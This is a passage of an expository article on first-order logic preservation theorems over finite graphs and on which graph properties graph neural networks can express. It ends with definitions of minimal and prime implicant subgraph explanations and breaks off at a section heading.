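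The standard ways of encoding structures in graphs do not work here, because the resulting properties do not survive deletion. Chen and Flum's encoding instead represents every mark and link by a motif, which deleting nodes can destroy but never create. The order of two elements depends only on whether one particular pair of nodes is adjacent, so it stays the same as long as those nodes remain. The property "the graph encodes either nothing or an ordering with a mark or link missing" therefore survives deletion. A first-order sentence defines this property, but no universal formula does. Its negation survives extension, but no existential formula defines that negation.

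Even when a finite list of forbidden graphs exists, it may be out of reach. Chen and Flum prove three results about first-order sentences on finite graphs:

- No algorithm can decide, for every sentence that survives deletion, whether it has a universal equivalent.
- No algorithm can compute a universal equivalent for every sentence that has one, and none can compute the list of forbidden induced subgraphs.
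- No computable function of a sentence's length bounds the length of its shortest universal equivalent. For example, there are sentences whose shortest universal equivalent is more than 2ⁿ symbols long, where n is the length of the sentence, and the same is true if one replaces 2ⁿ by any other computable function.

The proofs use the fact that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. For each program, Chen and Flum write a sentence whose length is proportional to that of the program. If the program stops, the list for this sentence must include a graph large enough to encode the entire run, which can be enormously long even for a short program. If the program never stops, the list needs no such graph. An algorithm that could compute the lists could therefore decide which programs stop.

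This is consistent with the search through formal proofs described above. That search is certain to succeed only if the two sentences are also equivalent on infinite graphs, and a sentence may have a universal equivalent only on finite graphs. But the length result holds even for sentences that stay true under deletion on all graphs, finite and infinite. The search always ends for those sentences, though no computable function bounds how long it takes.

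The difficulty also arises for natural properties, such as having tree-depth at most k. Tree-depth measures roughly how far a graph is from being a star. For every k, a finite list of forbidden induced subgraphs defines the finite graphs of tree-depth at most k, but Chen and Flum report that these lists are known only up to k = 3.

### What remains true of finite graphs

The test for non-existential properties uses only the fact that an existential formula true in a graph stays true in every extension of that graph. The proof of this fact works for graphs of any size and does not need the Łoś–Tarski theorem, so the results for "triangle-free", "all nodes are red" and "every two nodes are joined" also hold on finite graphs, as does the disjoint-union theorem. The converse fails on finite graphs, where a first-order property can be preserved by every extension even though no existential formula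 defines it. Showing that a property is existential therefore requires writing down a formula or finding another argument, for example that the property has only finitely many minimal graphs.

One such argument works whenever a sentence of the form ∃x₁ … ∃xₖ ∀y₁ … ∀yₘ θ, with θ quantifier-free, defines the property. Suppose the property is preserved under extension, and let G be a graph that has it. Some choice of nodes for x₁, …, xₖ makes the rest of the sentence true. The rest is a universal statement about those nodes, so it stays true when all other nodes are deleted. Every graph with the property therefore contains a graph on at most k nodes that also has it. Conversely, every graph that contains one of these small graphs has the property, because the property is preserved under extension. There are finitely many of these small graphs, so the property is existential. Chen and Flum prove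 the corresponding result for deletion, which they call Compton's theorem.

A counterexample to the finite version of Łoś–Tarski for extensions must therefore use at least the "for all, there is" form, and the sentence about chains can be written in exactly that form. *Extension Preservation in the Finite and Prefix Classes of First Order Logic* (2020) constructs, for every n, a first-order property that is preserved under extension on finite structures but cannot be defined by any sentence with n alternations between "for all" and "there is".

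The full theorem still holds on some restricted classes of finite graphs. *A Generalization of the Łoś-Tarski Preservation Theorem* lists acyclic structures, structures of bounded degree and structures of bounded treewidth, all under certain closure conditions. Bounded degree is the relevant case for molecules. Sparseness alone is not enough, since the theorem fails on planar graphs, a known result that *Preservation theorems on sparse classes revisited* (2024) restates. *Extension preservation on dense graph classes* (2024) reports that the theorem also fails on most natural dense classes of low complexity. Applying the test within a restricted class requires both the graph and its extension to belong to that class.

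Most explainers return ordinary subgraphs. Over finite and infinite graphs together, a first-order property survives the deletion of nodes and edges exactly when a finite list of forbidden ordinary subgraphs defines it. As far as Chen and Flum knew in January 2024, it was still an open problem whether this also holds over finite graphs alone.

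## Global properties that are neither existential nor universal

Some properties fail both tests from the previous section. One example is "every node has a neighbour", which holds in a graph of two nodes joined by an edge. Adding a third node without neighbours makes the property false, so no existential formula defines it. Deleting one of the two nodes instead leaves the other without a neighbour, so no universal formula defines it either. The property is still first-order, because ∀x ∃y E(x,y) defines it.

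Azzolin and colleagues mention this property and long-range dependencies as global properties that purely existential statements cannot express. The reasons are quite different for the two, and the difference matters because some "global" properties still depend on only a few nodes in each graph.

### Witnesses without a size limit

"Contains a cycle" survives every extension but is not existential, because it has infinitely many minimal graphs, as the previous section showed. Every graph with the property has a part that proves it, namely a cycle, but the smallest such part can be arbitrarily large. No existential formula with k ≥ 2 variables can express the property. If the formula holds on the cycle with k + 1 nodes, its witness leaves out at least one node, so the formula also holds on the path that remains when that node is deleted, and a path contains no cycle.

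Containing a cycle becomes an existential property if the cycle's length is bounded. For example, a graph contains a cycle with at most ten nodes exactly when it contains at least one of eight motifs, the cycles with three to ten nodes.

Long-range dependencies work the same way. "Two red nodes are at most five steps apart" is existential, because six variables are enough to describe a walk from one to the other. "Some path connects two red nodes" is not. If an existential formula with k variables expressed it, the formula would hold on a path with k + 1 nodes whose only red nodes are its ends, and at most k of those nodes would form the witness. Deleting a node outside the witness would leave the formula true, but it would also separate the red ends or remove one of them, making the property false. So the remark by Azzolin and colleagues is right about dependencies of unlimited range, but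 a dependency with a fixed range can be existential.

### Properties beyond first-order logic

No first-order sentence defines "contains a cycle", "is connected", "has an even number of nodes" or "has more red nodes than blue ones". A short argument using a two-player game is enough to prove this for the last two.

Two players, Spoiler and Duplicator, play the Ehrenfeucht–Fraïssé game on two graphs for a fixed number m of rounds. In each round, Spoiler picks a node in either graph and Duplicator answers with a node in the other. Duplicator wins if the two nodes picked in each round have the same colours, and if any two picks in one graph are equal, or adjacent, exactly when the corresponding picks in the other are. As Sankaran, Adsul and Chakraborty (2014) recall in *A Generalization of the Łoś-Tarski Preservation Theorem over Classes of Finite Structures*, Duplicator can always win the m-round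 game exactly when the two graphs agree on every sentence whose quantifiers are nested at most m deep.

Suppose two graphs have no edges or colours, and one has m nodes while the other has m + 1. Whenever Spoiler picks a new node, Duplicator picks a new node in the other graph, and whenever Spoiler repeats a node, Duplicator repeats the matching one. Both graphs have enough nodes for m rounds, so Duplicator wins. The same sentences of nesting depth m are therefore true in both graphs, although exactly one graph has an even number of nodes. Since this works for every m, no first-order sentence can define the property of having an even number of nodes.

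For "more red than blue", we compare a graph of m red and m blue nodes with one of m + 1 red and m blue nodes, and Duplicator also matches colours. First-order logic can count up to any number fixed in the formula, but it cannot compare two numbers that both grow with the graph. Connectivity and cycles need an argument about edges, which we give below using Gaifman's theorem.

### "There are k nodes such that for all others ..."

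A sentence can mix quantifiers and still depend on a few nodes. "Exactly one node is red" and "some node is joined to all others" have the forms

∃x ∀y (Red(y) ↔ y = x) and ∃x ∀y (y = x ∨ E(x,y)),

where ↔ means "if and only if". Neither property is existential, since adding another red node destroys the first and adding a node without neighbours destroys the second. Neither is universal, since we can delete the only red node, or the centre of a star with two leaves.

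But both properties survive deletion as long as we keep one particular node. Whatever else we delete, the only red node is still the only one, and a node joined to all others is still joined to all that remain.

A core of a graph G for a property is a set of nodes such that every induced subgraph of G containing the set has the property. If a sentence of the form ∃x₁ … ∃xₖ ∀y₁ … ∀yₘ θ, with θ quantifier-free, is true of G, the nodes chosen for x₁, …, xₖ form a core of at most k nodes. The rest of the sentence is a universal statement about these nodes, so, as in the previous section, it stays true when any other nodes are deleted.

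*Revisiting the generalized Łoś-Tarski theorem* (Sankaran, 2018) calls such a core a "k-crux" and illustrates it with dominating sets. A dominating set is a set of nodes such that every node outside it has a neighbour in it. The sentence for "there is a dominating set of at most k nodes" has k "there is" quantifiers followed by a single "for all". Any dominating set of at most k nodes is a core. For k = 1, the property is "some node is joined to all others".

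Purely existential and purely universal properties are special cases. A universal property still holds after any deletion, so even the empty set is a core. For an existential property, the witness is a core, and the property also still holds after nodes are added.

To find out whether any graph satisfies a sentence with k "there is" quantifiers followed by m "for all" quantifiers, we need to check only the finitely many graphs with at most k nodes, because the sentence stays true when we delete everything outside the core. Checking the "for all" part on each of these graphs requires at most kᵐ assignments. Sankaran, Adsul and Chakraborty (2013), in *Generalizations of the Łoś-Tarski Preservation Theorem*, contrast this with sentences that begin with more than two "for all" quantifiers followed by "there is" quantifiers, for which no algorithm can decide in general whether a sentence has a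 model.

### The converse theorem and its scope

Suppose every graph with a certain first-order property has a core of at most k nodes. This does not immediately show that a sentence with k "there is" quantifiers followed by "for all" quantifiers defines the property, because a core need not be a witness: its nodes may not work as values for x₁, …, xₖ. In an example that is not from the papers, a graph has an edge vw and a third node u without neighbours. The property "there is a dominating set of at most two nodes" is true of this graph, since v and u dominate it. The set {v, w} is a core, because the only induced subgraphs that contain both nodes are the edge alone and the whole graph, and both have the property. Yet v and w do not dominate u. Sankaran, Adsul and Chakraborty (2013) give a more extreme example. In the natural numbers ordered by ≤, the sentence "some element is at most as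 large as every element" has only 0 as a witness, but each number on its own is a core, because every nonempty set of natural numbers has a least element.

The answer is still yes, provided that infinite structures count. Sankaran and colleagues proved in 2013 that a first-order sentence is equivalent to one with k "there is" quantifiers followed by "for all" quantifiers if and only if every structure that satisfies it, finite or infinite, has a core of at most k elements. For k = 0 this is the Łoś–Tarski theorem for deletion. Sankaran's later proof also covers structures that satisfy given background axioms, so the theorem applies to undirected graphs without loops, again finite and infinite ones together. It applies only to properties that some first-order sentence defines. For example, every graph without cycles has the empty core, but no first-order sentence defines "has no cycle".

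On finite structures alone, the converse fails for every k. Sankaran's counterexample adds a set of marked elements to the chains with S-links from the previous section. The sentence is true if the conditions on the order and the links hold and either a link is missing or more than k elements are marked. On finite structures, the sentence stays true after any deletion, because removing an element from a complete chain leaves a link missing and further deletions never restore it, so the empty set is always a core.

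Suppose nevertheless that an equivalent sentence had k "there is" quantifiers followed by n "for all" quantifiers. Take a complete chain with k + 1 marked elements, placed very far apart. At least one marked element has none of the k witnesses near it. If we remove its mark, then for any n elements of the altered chain, we can still find n elements of the original with the same order, links and marks by shifting some of them slightly. The "for all" part therefore stays true, so the supposed equivalent is true of the altered chain. But the altered chain has only k marks and no missing link, so Sankaran's sentence is false of it.

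One more "there is" quantifier is enough for this sentence, since we can then name k + 1 marked elements. Sankaran therefore asked whether, on finite structures, every first-order property with cores of bounded size has a definition of the form "there are ... such that for all ...", perhaps with more than k "there is" quantifiers. *Extension Preservation in the Finite and Prefix Classes of First Order Logic* shows that the answer is no. It constructs sentences whose negations remain true when elements are deleted from a finite structure. These negations therefore have the empty core, but they have no definition of this form.

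The converse does hold on some restricted classes of finite structures. Sankaran and colleagues proved it in 2014 for every k on linear orders and on words and trees over a finite alphabet. It fails for every k ≥ 2 on graphs that are disjoint unions of paths, although the Łoś–Tarski theorem, which is the case k = 0, holds there. So even on graphs this simple, a positive answer for k = 0 doesn't imply one for larger k.

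### Why "every node has a neighbour" has no bounded core

The easy direction, which also holds on finite graphs, is enough to show that no sentence of the form ∃x₁ … ∃xₖ ∀y₁ … ∀yₘ θ defines "every node has a neighbour". In a graph of k + 1 disjoint edges, every node has a neighbour, but any set C of at most k nodes misses at least one edge entirely. Deleting one end of that edge leaves a graph that still contains C but in which the other end has no neighbour, so C is not a core.

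A set C is a core for "every node has a neighbour" if and only if every node of the graph, including those in C, has a neighbour in C (this description is not from the papers). If some node v has no neighbour in C, deleting everything except C and v leaves v with no neighbour at all. If every node has a neighbour in C, the property survives as long as C is kept, whichever other nodes are deleted. The size of the smallest core depends on how the graph is built. In a star with a million leaves, the centre and one leaf form a core, while in a graph of disjoint edges the only core is the whole graph.

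The negation, "some node has no neighbour", has a one-node core in every graph where it is true, since any node without neighbours is a core. A "no" from this classifier therefore depends only on a single node and its lack of edges, whereas a "yes" may depend on every node.

"Every node has a neighbour" does pass from parts to the whole in another way. If every node of a graph lies in an induced subgraph where the property is true, then every node has a neighbour in that subgraph, and therefore in the whole graph. Sankaran and colleagues prove a general version, again for finite and infinite structures together. A first-order sentence is equivalent to one with k "for all" quantifiers followed by "there is" quantifiers exactly when it is true of every structure in which each set of at most k elements lies in an induced substructure where the sentence is true.

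For k = 1, the parts only need to cover every node. Triangle-freeness needs k = 3, because the three edges of a triangle, taken as separate subgraphs, cover every pair of its nodes and are each triangle-free, but together they form a triangle.

### Few witnesses and short distances

People call a property "local" for two largely unrelated reasons. A few nodes may be enough to establish it, or we may be able to check it by looking only a short distance around each node.

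"There are two red nodes" is local in the sense that it needs few witnesses. It is existential even though the two nodes may be at opposite ends of the graph or in different components. The universal property "triangle-free" is local in the sense of distance, because it only requires that no node has two adjacent neighbours. "Every node has a neighbour" is also local in the sense of distance, but it has no bounded core.

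Haim Gaifman proved in 1982 that every first-order property is local in the sense of distance. The distance between two nodes is the number of edges on a shortest path between them, and the neighbourhood of radius r around a node consists of all nodes at distance at most r. A basic local sentence has the following form:

*There are k nodes, any two of them more than 2r apart, and the neighbourhood of radius r around each of them satisfies a given condition ψ.*

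The distance requirement keeps the k neighbourhoods from overlapping. By Gaifman's theorem, as stated in *When Locality Meets Preservation*, every first-order sentence is equivalent to one built from finitely many basic local sentences using "and", "or" and "not".

Some of our properties are easy to rewrite in this way. "Triangle-free" is the negation of "there is a node in a triangle", which has k = 1 and r = 1. "There are two red nodes" becomes "there are two red nodes more than two steps apart, or there is a red node with another red node within two steps of it". "Some node is joined to all others" refers to the entire graph, but it is equivalent to "no two nodes are more than two steps apart, and some node is adjacent to every other node within two steps of it".

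A basic local sentence need not be existential, even though it begins with "there are". *When Locality Meets Preservation* gives the example "there are two nodes more than two steps apart". Adding a common neighbour brings the two nodes within two steps of each other, which can make the sentence false. But deleting other nodes never shortens a distance, so the two nodes form a core.

Gaifman's theorem also shows why first-order logic cannot express connectivity. We need two graphs, one connected and one not, that look the same in every small neighbourhood. *When Locality Meets Preservation* compares a long path with a long cycle and finds that every small neighbourhood in the cycle also occurs in a path of the same length, but the reverse is false because an end of the path has only one neighbour. We therefore include a path in both graphs, which is a standard comparison not taken from the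 paper. Let A be a single path with 2n nodes, and let B be a path with n nodes together with a separate cycle with n nodes.

Suppose a first-order sentence defined connectivity. By Gaifman's theorem it is a combination of finitely many basic local sentences, so we can choose n much larger than all their values of k and r. Consider one of these basic local sentences. Away from the ends of the paths, every neighbourhood of radius r in both graphs is a path with 2r + 1 nodes. If such a neighbourhood satisfies ψ, both graphs contain k such nodes far enough apart. If it does not, only nodes close to an end can satisfy ψ. Each graph has exactly two ends, which look the same in both graphs, and nodes close to the same end are too close together to count twice. So A and B satisfy the same basic local sentences, and the supposed definition of connectivity must hold in both or neither, which is a contradiction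 because A is connected and B is not. The same pair shows that no first-order sentence defines "contains a cycle", since B contains a cycle and A does not.

Properties that survive extension combine the two senses of "local". *When Locality Meets Preservation* proves that, over all finite structures, every first-order sentence preserved under extension is equivalent to one of the form "there are k elements whose neighbourhoods of radius r together satisfy a given condition", including the sentences that refute the finite version of Łoś–Tarski. This form limits the number of neighbourhoods but not their size. In a linear order, for example, every two elements are related, so the neighbourhood of radius 1 around any element is the entire structure.

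### The properties side by side

For each property, the table gives the smallest k such that every graph with the property has a core of at most k nodes. For "contains a cycle" there is no such k, because the only core of a cycle is the whole cycle. There is no such k for "connected" either, because deleting any inner node of a path disconnects it. For "even number of nodes", deleting a single node changes the answer. For "more red than blue", take m + 1 red and m blue nodes, with m ≥ k. If we delete every red node outside a set of k nodes, at most k red nodes remain, which is no more than the m blue nodes.

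| Property | Survives adding nodes | Survives deleting nodes | Core size | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a triangle | yes | no | 3 | existential |
| At least two red nodes | yes | no | 2 | existential |
| Triangle-free | no | yes | 0 | universal |
| Exactly one red node | no | no | 1 | "there is, for all" |
| Some node is joined to all others | no | no | 1 | "there is, for all" |
| Some node has no neighbour | no | no | 1 | "there is, for all" |
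| Every node has a neighbour | no | no | unbounded | "for all, there is" |
| Contains a cycle | yes | no | unbounded | not first-order |
| Has no cycle | no | yes | 0 | not first-order |
| Connected | no | no | unbounded | not first-order |
| Even number of nodes | no | no | unbounded | not first-order |
| More red nodes than blue | no | no | unbounded | not first-order |

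## Which of these properties a graph neural network can test

If a graph neural network can test for a property, it can also test for the negation, since one only has to swap its two answers. Negation turns existential formulas into universal ones, so the properties that GNNs can test for are certainly not just the existential ones. They do not include all the existential ones either. All four combinations occur:

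| | Some GNN can test for it | No GNN can test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Existential | some node has three neighbours | contains a triangle |
| Global | every node has a neighbour; more red nodes than blue | triangle-free; connected |

The "global" row includes universal properties and properties that are neither existential nor universal. As before, one set of weights must work for graphs of every size.

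### Three networks built by hand

For "some node has at least three neighbours", one layer is enough. Every node starts with the number 1, and the layer computes

new x(v) = ReLU( (sum of x(u) over all neighbours u of v) − 2 ).

Each node's sum is its number of neighbours, so the result is 0 for a node with at most two neighbours and at least 1 for any other node. The readout adds up the results and answers "yes" if the total is at least 1. On the four-node drawing from the first section (a triangle abc with d attached to c), the sums for a, b, c and d are 2, 2, 3 and 1. The layer turns them into 0, 0, 1 and 0, so the total is 1 and the answer is "yes". If we delete d, every node gets 0 and the answer is "no".

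For "every node has a neighbour", the layer computes ReLU(1 − sum) instead, which is 1 for a node without neighbours and 0 for any other. The readout counts the nodes without neighbours, and the answer is "yes" if minus this count is at least 0. The property has no bounded core, but the network can still test it because the readout covers all nodes at once.

A GNN can test "more red nodes than blue" without passing messages between nodes. Each node's vector has one entry for red and one for blue, the readout sums each entry over all nodes, and the answer is "yes" if the red total minus the blue total is at least 1. No first-order sentence defines this property, so GNNs can express properties that first-order logic cannot. On graphs with at most N nodes, however, a first-order sentence does define it: "for some k between 1 and N, at least k nodes are red and fewer than k are blue". When Xu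 (2025) matches networks with logics in *Towards a Complete Logical Framework for GNN Expressiveness*, it is enough that for every N some formula agrees with the network on all graphs with at most N nodes, and the formula can differ for different N.

### The six-cycle and the two triangles

One pair of uncoloured graphs proves all the negative entries in the table. The first is a six-node cycle, and the second is two separate triangles. Both have six nodes, and every node has two neighbours.

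Suppose the network is as powerful as possible, with a readout in every layer and arbitrary functions in place of sums and ReLU. Each node's new vector then depends on its own vector, the collection of its neighbours' vectors, and the collection of all vectors in the graph. All twelve nodes start with the same vector s. In the first round, every node in either graph combines its own s with two copies from its neighbours and six from the whole graph, so all twelve get the same new vector. The same happens in every later round. The final readout therefore receives six copies of the same vector from each graph, and the network gives both graphs the same label. For example, if each node starts with the number 1 and adds its neighbours' numbers to its own in each round, every node has 3 after one round and 9 after two, and the total is then 54 in both graphs.

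The two triangles are not connected, while the six-cycle is connected and triangle-free. So no GNN can test whether a graph is connected, contains a triangle or is triangle-free, whatever its weights or number of layers. Nor can a GNN test whether a graph contains a path on four nodes as an ordinary subgraph, because the six-cycle contains such a path and the two triangles, with only three nodes each, do not. An ordinary program finds such paths quickly, so computing time is not the obstacle.

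The same idea works for every motif F that contains a cycle of odd length. (This argument and the next example are not from the papers cited here.) The first graph consists of two separate copies of F, in which the copies of each node v are called v₀ and v₁. The second graph has the same nodes, but for every edge uv of F, it has the edges u₀v₁ and u₁v₀ instead of u₀v₀ and u₁v₁. If F is a triangle, the second graph is a six-cycle. In both graphs, each copy of v is joined to exactly one copy of each neighbour of v, so by the same induction every node has the same vector in both graphs after every round. But every edge of the second graph joins a node with index 0 to one with index 1, so all its cycles have even length and it does not contain F. Therefore no GNN can test for a clique with three or more nodes, a five-cycle or a house, with or without colours.

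The same limit applies to molecules such as decalin and bicyclopentyl, which both have the formula C₁₀H₁₈. Decalin consists of two rings of six carbon atoms that share a bond, and bicyclopentyl consists of two rings of five carbon atoms joined by a bond. In each molecule, two carbon atoms have three carbon neighbours and are bonded to each other, four more are next to one of these two, and the remaining four are one step further out and bonded to each other in pairs. Corresponding atoms therefore have the same vectors in every round, so a GNN that starts from the chemical elements gives both molecules the same label and cannot test for a ring of six carbon atoms.

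A design with more than one vector per node avoids the problem. Some of the networks Xu analyses keep a vector for every pair of nodes (x,y) and update it from the vectors of (x,z) and (z,y), for every node z. Squaring the adjacency matrix combines entries in the same pattern, so such a network can test for triangles. But for a graph with n nodes, it has to store n² vectors and process n³ combinations in each layer.

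### Two variables and counting

Much of the work on GNNs and logic starts from Barceló, Kostylev and colleagues (2020), in *The Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks*. They compare GNNs with C2, the first-order formulas that use at most two variables but may also use counting quantifiers, such as ∃≥3 y for "there are at least three nodes y such that". "Some node has at least three neighbours" needs four variables in ordinary first-order logic but only two in C2: ∃x ∃≥3 y E(x,y). Grohe gives the sentence ∀x ∃≥d y E(x,y), which for d = 1 is "every node has a neighbour". A formula may also reuse its variables. For example,

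∃x ∃y ( E(x,y) ∧ ∃x (E(y,x) ∧ Red(x)) )

means that some walk of two steps ends at a red node.

*Aggregate-Combine-Readout GNNs Can Express Logical Classifiers Beyond the Logic C2* (Hauke and Wałęga, 2026) cites an earlier result that some C2 sentence distinguishes two graphs exactly when some GNN does. No GNN distinguishes the six-cycle from the two triangles, so no C2 sentence can define "contains a triangle" either. The result does not settle which properties a single GNN can test for, because it allows a different GNN for each pair of graphs.

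Barceló and colleagues proved two results about single networks. Both concern node classifiers, which label each node of a graph, but one can treat a graph property as a node property that holds of all nodes or none. First, the first-order properties that networks without readout can test for are exactly those of graded modal logic, whose formulas describe a node v using colours, "not", "and", and "at least k neighbours of v satisfy φ". Second, networks with a readout in every layer can test for every property that C2 can define. In their experiments on synthetic data labelled by C2 formulas, networks without readout struggled to fit even the training data, while those with readout generalised to graph sizes not in the training set.

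To turn a formula into a network, the construction gives each subformula its own entry in the node vectors, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Each layer computes the next larger subformulas and clips the results to the range from 0 to 1. One choice of weights is as follows, where φ(v) stands for the entry of φ at v:

| Subformula | Value at v before clipping |
|---|---|
| not φ | 1 − φ(v) |
| φ and ψ | φ(v) + ψ(v) − 1 |
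| at least k neighbours satisfy φ | sum over neighbours − k + 1 |
| at least k nodes satisfy φ | sum over all nodes − k + 1 |
| at least k non-neighbours other than v satisfy φ | sum over all nodes − sum over neighbours − φ(v) − k + 1 |

The last row requires exact sums, because it obtains the number of non-neighbours by subtraction.

### Exact matches for bounded networks

Whether C2 also covers all the first-order properties that networks with readout can test for remained open for five years. The answer is simpler for networks that can count only up to a limit. Cuenca Grau, Feng and Wałęga (2026), in *The Correspondence Between Bounded Graph Neural Networks and Fragments of First-Order Logic*, call an aggregation function k-bounded if more than k copies of a vector have the same effect as k copies. The maximum is 1-bounded, and the sum of the k largest values is k-bounded, but the ordinary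 sum and the mean are not bounded for any k. They prove six exact matches:

| Each node receives vectors from | Presence only (k = 1) | Counting up to some k |
|---|---|---|
| its neighbours | basic modal logic | graded modal logic |
| its neighbours, and all nodes | modal logic with "some node in the graph" | graded modal logic with "at least k nodes in the graph" |
| its neighbours, and its non-neighbours separately | first-order logic with two variables | C2 |

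The third row is necessary because a bounded readout cannot do the subtraction used in the construction above. For example, it cannot identify the nodes with exactly k non-neighbours.

These matches cover every property that the networks can test for, whereas the result of Barceló and colleagues for networks without readout covers only first-order ones. This is because a bounded network can produce only finitely many different vectors, however large the graph, so a formula can list all the cases. For example, with one colour and k = 1, a network that uses only neighbours starts with two possible vectors and has at most 8 after one layer and 2,048 after two. Bounded networks therefore cannot test whether a graph has more red nodes than blue.

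### Beyond C2

For unbounded networks, however, Hauke and Wałęga answered the open question in the negative with a first-order property that a GNN with readout can test for and that C2 cannot define. The property is that the arrows of a directed graph form a strict linear order. The usual definition needs three variables for transitivity (if x comes before y and y before z, then x comes before z). Their network instead checks that an arrow joins every two nodes and that no two nodes have the same number of incoming arrows. It first gives a node with n incoming arrows the number 10ⁿ. In a linear order, the nodes before that node have 0, 1, …, n − 1 incoming arrows, so their numbers add up to 11…1, with n ones, which the network can check.

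To show that C2 cannot define the property, Hauke and Wałęga take a very long order and reverse one arrow near the middle, between two nodes that are two places apart, which creates a cycle. Any given C2 formula has the same truth value before and after the change if the order is long enough, because the formula counts only up to a fixed number. For undirected graphs, they encode each arrow as a three-edge path whose two middle nodes have different colours.

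Their network depends on powers of ten and a custom readout, which networks used in practice do not have. Funk and Kojelis showed that ordinary sums and ReLU are enough. They prove that a directed graph with n nodes is a strict linear order exactly when it has n(n−1)/2 arrows and n(n−1)(n−2)/6 walks of two steps. For example, an order on three nodes has one such walk, but reversing the arrow from the first node to the last creates a cycle, which has three. A network can compute these numbers by having each node add up its outgoing arrows, using a second round to count the two-step walks from each node, and totalling the results with a readout. Repeated readouts of the number 1 give n, n² and n³. To check that p = q, the network computes ReLU(p − q) + ReLU(q − p), which is 0 only if they are equal. Six layers are enough. An encoding with coloured nodes again extends the result to undirected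 graphs.

The extra power comes from combining unbounded sums over neighbours with a readout. Funk and Kojelis show that if the aggregation over neighbours is bounded, or if every graph has at most some fixed number of neighbours per node, a GNN can test exactly the first-order properties expressible in graded modal logic with global counting. The second case includes molecules. It also includes the six-cycle and the two triangles, so limiting the number of neighbours does not make triangles or rings testable.

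Nobody has yet found a logic that exactly matches GNNs with unbounded sums and readout. In July 2026, Funk and Kojelis's *Towards Understanding the Expressive Power of GNNs with Global Readout (Extended Summary)* suggested starting from FO+C, which extends first-order logic with arithmetic on counts.

### Monotone networks and existential formulas

Some architectures guarantee that a positive label expresses an existential property. A GNN is monotone if larger inputs and additional neighbours never lower its values, which holds when it uses sums, non-negative weights and ReLU. Wałęga and Cuenca Grau (2026), in *Preservation Theorems for Unravelling-Invariant Classes*, prove that monotone node classifiers without readout match the negation-free formulas of graded modal logic. Such a network can test whether a node has at least two red neighbours, but not whether it has exactly two or an even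 number. If it takes the maximum over neighbours instead of the sum, it can only test whether the node has any red neighbour.

In *Structural Preservation and the Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks*, Wałęga and Cuenca Grau (2026) add an initial layer that transforms each node's colours separately. With this layer, the networks can test conditions with negated colours, such as "at least two neighbours that are not red", and express exactly the existential formulas of graded modal logic. Each such formula translates into an existential first-order formula about the node.

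Conversely, whatever the architecture, if every node that a GNN without readout accepts in a directed graph is still accepted in every extension of that graph, then an existential formula of graded modal logic defines what the GNN accepts. This version of the Łoś–Tarski theorem holds on finite graphs, where the original fails, because such a network is local. With L layers, its value at v depends only on the tree of all walks of at most L steps from v. Wałęga and Cuenca Grau prove that any infinite sequence of trees of bounded height contains one that embeds in a later one. The number of minimal accepted trees is therefore finite, and a formula can list them.

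The second paper also states the converse for undirected graphs, but there it is false. A counterexample, which is not from the papers, is the property "from v one can walk three steps without turning straight back". Extensions preserve this property, and a GNN without readout can test for it, since graded modal logic can express it: either v has exactly one neighbour, and that neighbour has a neighbour with at least two neighbours, or v has a neighbour u such that at least two neighbours of u have at least two neighbours each. On the path a–b–c–d, the property is true of a and false of c. But the only neighbour of a is b, which is also a neighbour of c, so every existential formula of graded modal logic that is true of a is true of c. The proof fails because the tree of walks includes steps back, so when the tree is undirected, each inner node has both its predecessor and a copy of its predecessor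 as neighbours. The match for monotone networks still holds, since these cannot accept a and reject c either.

These results all concern node labels, and Wałęga and Cuenca Grau leave labels for whole graphs as an open problem. One direction is easy, because in a monotone network that ends with a sum over all nodes, non-negative values and weights ensure that adding nodes never turns a "yes" into a "no".

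### Good scores on triangle and clique benchmarks

A message-passing GNN that scores well on a benchmark for triangles or larger cliques must be using something other than an exact test for them, such as the number of edges or how many neighbours each node has. This can work perfectly on a particular dataset, as counting edges probably does on BA-2Motifs.

Graphs on which the network fails are easy to construct. Any triangle-free graph G can be extended by adding either a separate six-cycle or two separate triangles, with all six new nodes the same colour. The argument for the original pair still applies, because the nodes of G also have the same vectors in both versions. The network therefore gives both versions the same label, although only one contains a triangle, so one of the labels is wrong. Every triangle-free graph in the test set can be extended in this way to produce an error, even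 if the network labels all the test graphs correctly.

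## Why a small subgraph can explain the presence of a motif

If an existential formula with k variables is true of a graph, the graph contains a witness of at most k nodes, and the formula stays true in every extension of that witness. Anyone who knows the formula and sees the witness can therefore tell the label without looking at the rest of the graph. However, explainers look for a subgraph that meets some definition of an explanation, not directly for a witness. Whether this subgraph is a good reason for the label depends on both the definition and the property.

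### Minimal and prime implicant explanations

Let g be a classifier and G a graph. In *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, Azzolin and colleagues call a subgraph R of G a minimal explanation of the label g(G) if

- g(R) = g(G), and
- no smaller subgraph of G has this label.

The first preprint, from February 2025, used the name "trivial explanation" for the same thing. A subgraph R is a prime implicant explanation if

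- every graph R′ with R ⊆ R′ ⊆ G has the label g(G), and
- no proper subgraph of R meets this condition.

We test a minimal explanation by classifying R alone, but for a prime implicant explanation we must also add back the rest of G in every possible combination and check that the label never changes.

The term "prime implicant explanation" comes from propositional logic. Suppose a bank approves a loan if the applicant has a high income and no debts, or if the applicant has a guarantor. An applicant who meets all three conditions has two prime implicant explanations for the approval, "high income and no debts" and "guarantor". Each guarantees approval whatever the other facts are, and would not if any part of it were removed. Such a set of facts is also called an abductive explanation, as in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (2024). Weinbauer (2025), in *Prime Implicant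 Explanations for Reaction Feasibility Prediction*, uses the graph version to explain why a classifier labels a chemical reaction as feasible.

A graph classifier can label any subgraph, because a subgraph is itself a graph, whereas a bank cannot classify a loan application with most of the boxes empty. Minimal explanations rely on being able to label subgraphs. They treat the parts of G outside R as absent rather than unknown, so R may have its label only because those parts are absent. A prime implicant explanation avoids this problem for the parts of G, but not for nodes that G does not contain.

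The definitions also use different notions of "small". A minimal explanation has the smallest size of all subgraphs with the label, while a prime implicant explanation only has to be a subgraph from which nothing more can be removed. Suppose the classifier tests for "a triangle or a four-cycle", and G consists of a separate triangle and four-cycle. Both are prime implicant explanations, but only the triangle is minimal. If the test is for "a four-clique or a five-cycle", and G consists of one of each, the minimal explanation depends on whether we count nodes or edges. The clique has fewer nodes (four against five), but the cycle has fewer edges (five against six). Azzolin and colleagues allow size to mean the number of nodes, edges, features or a combination of them.

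### What the training loss rewards

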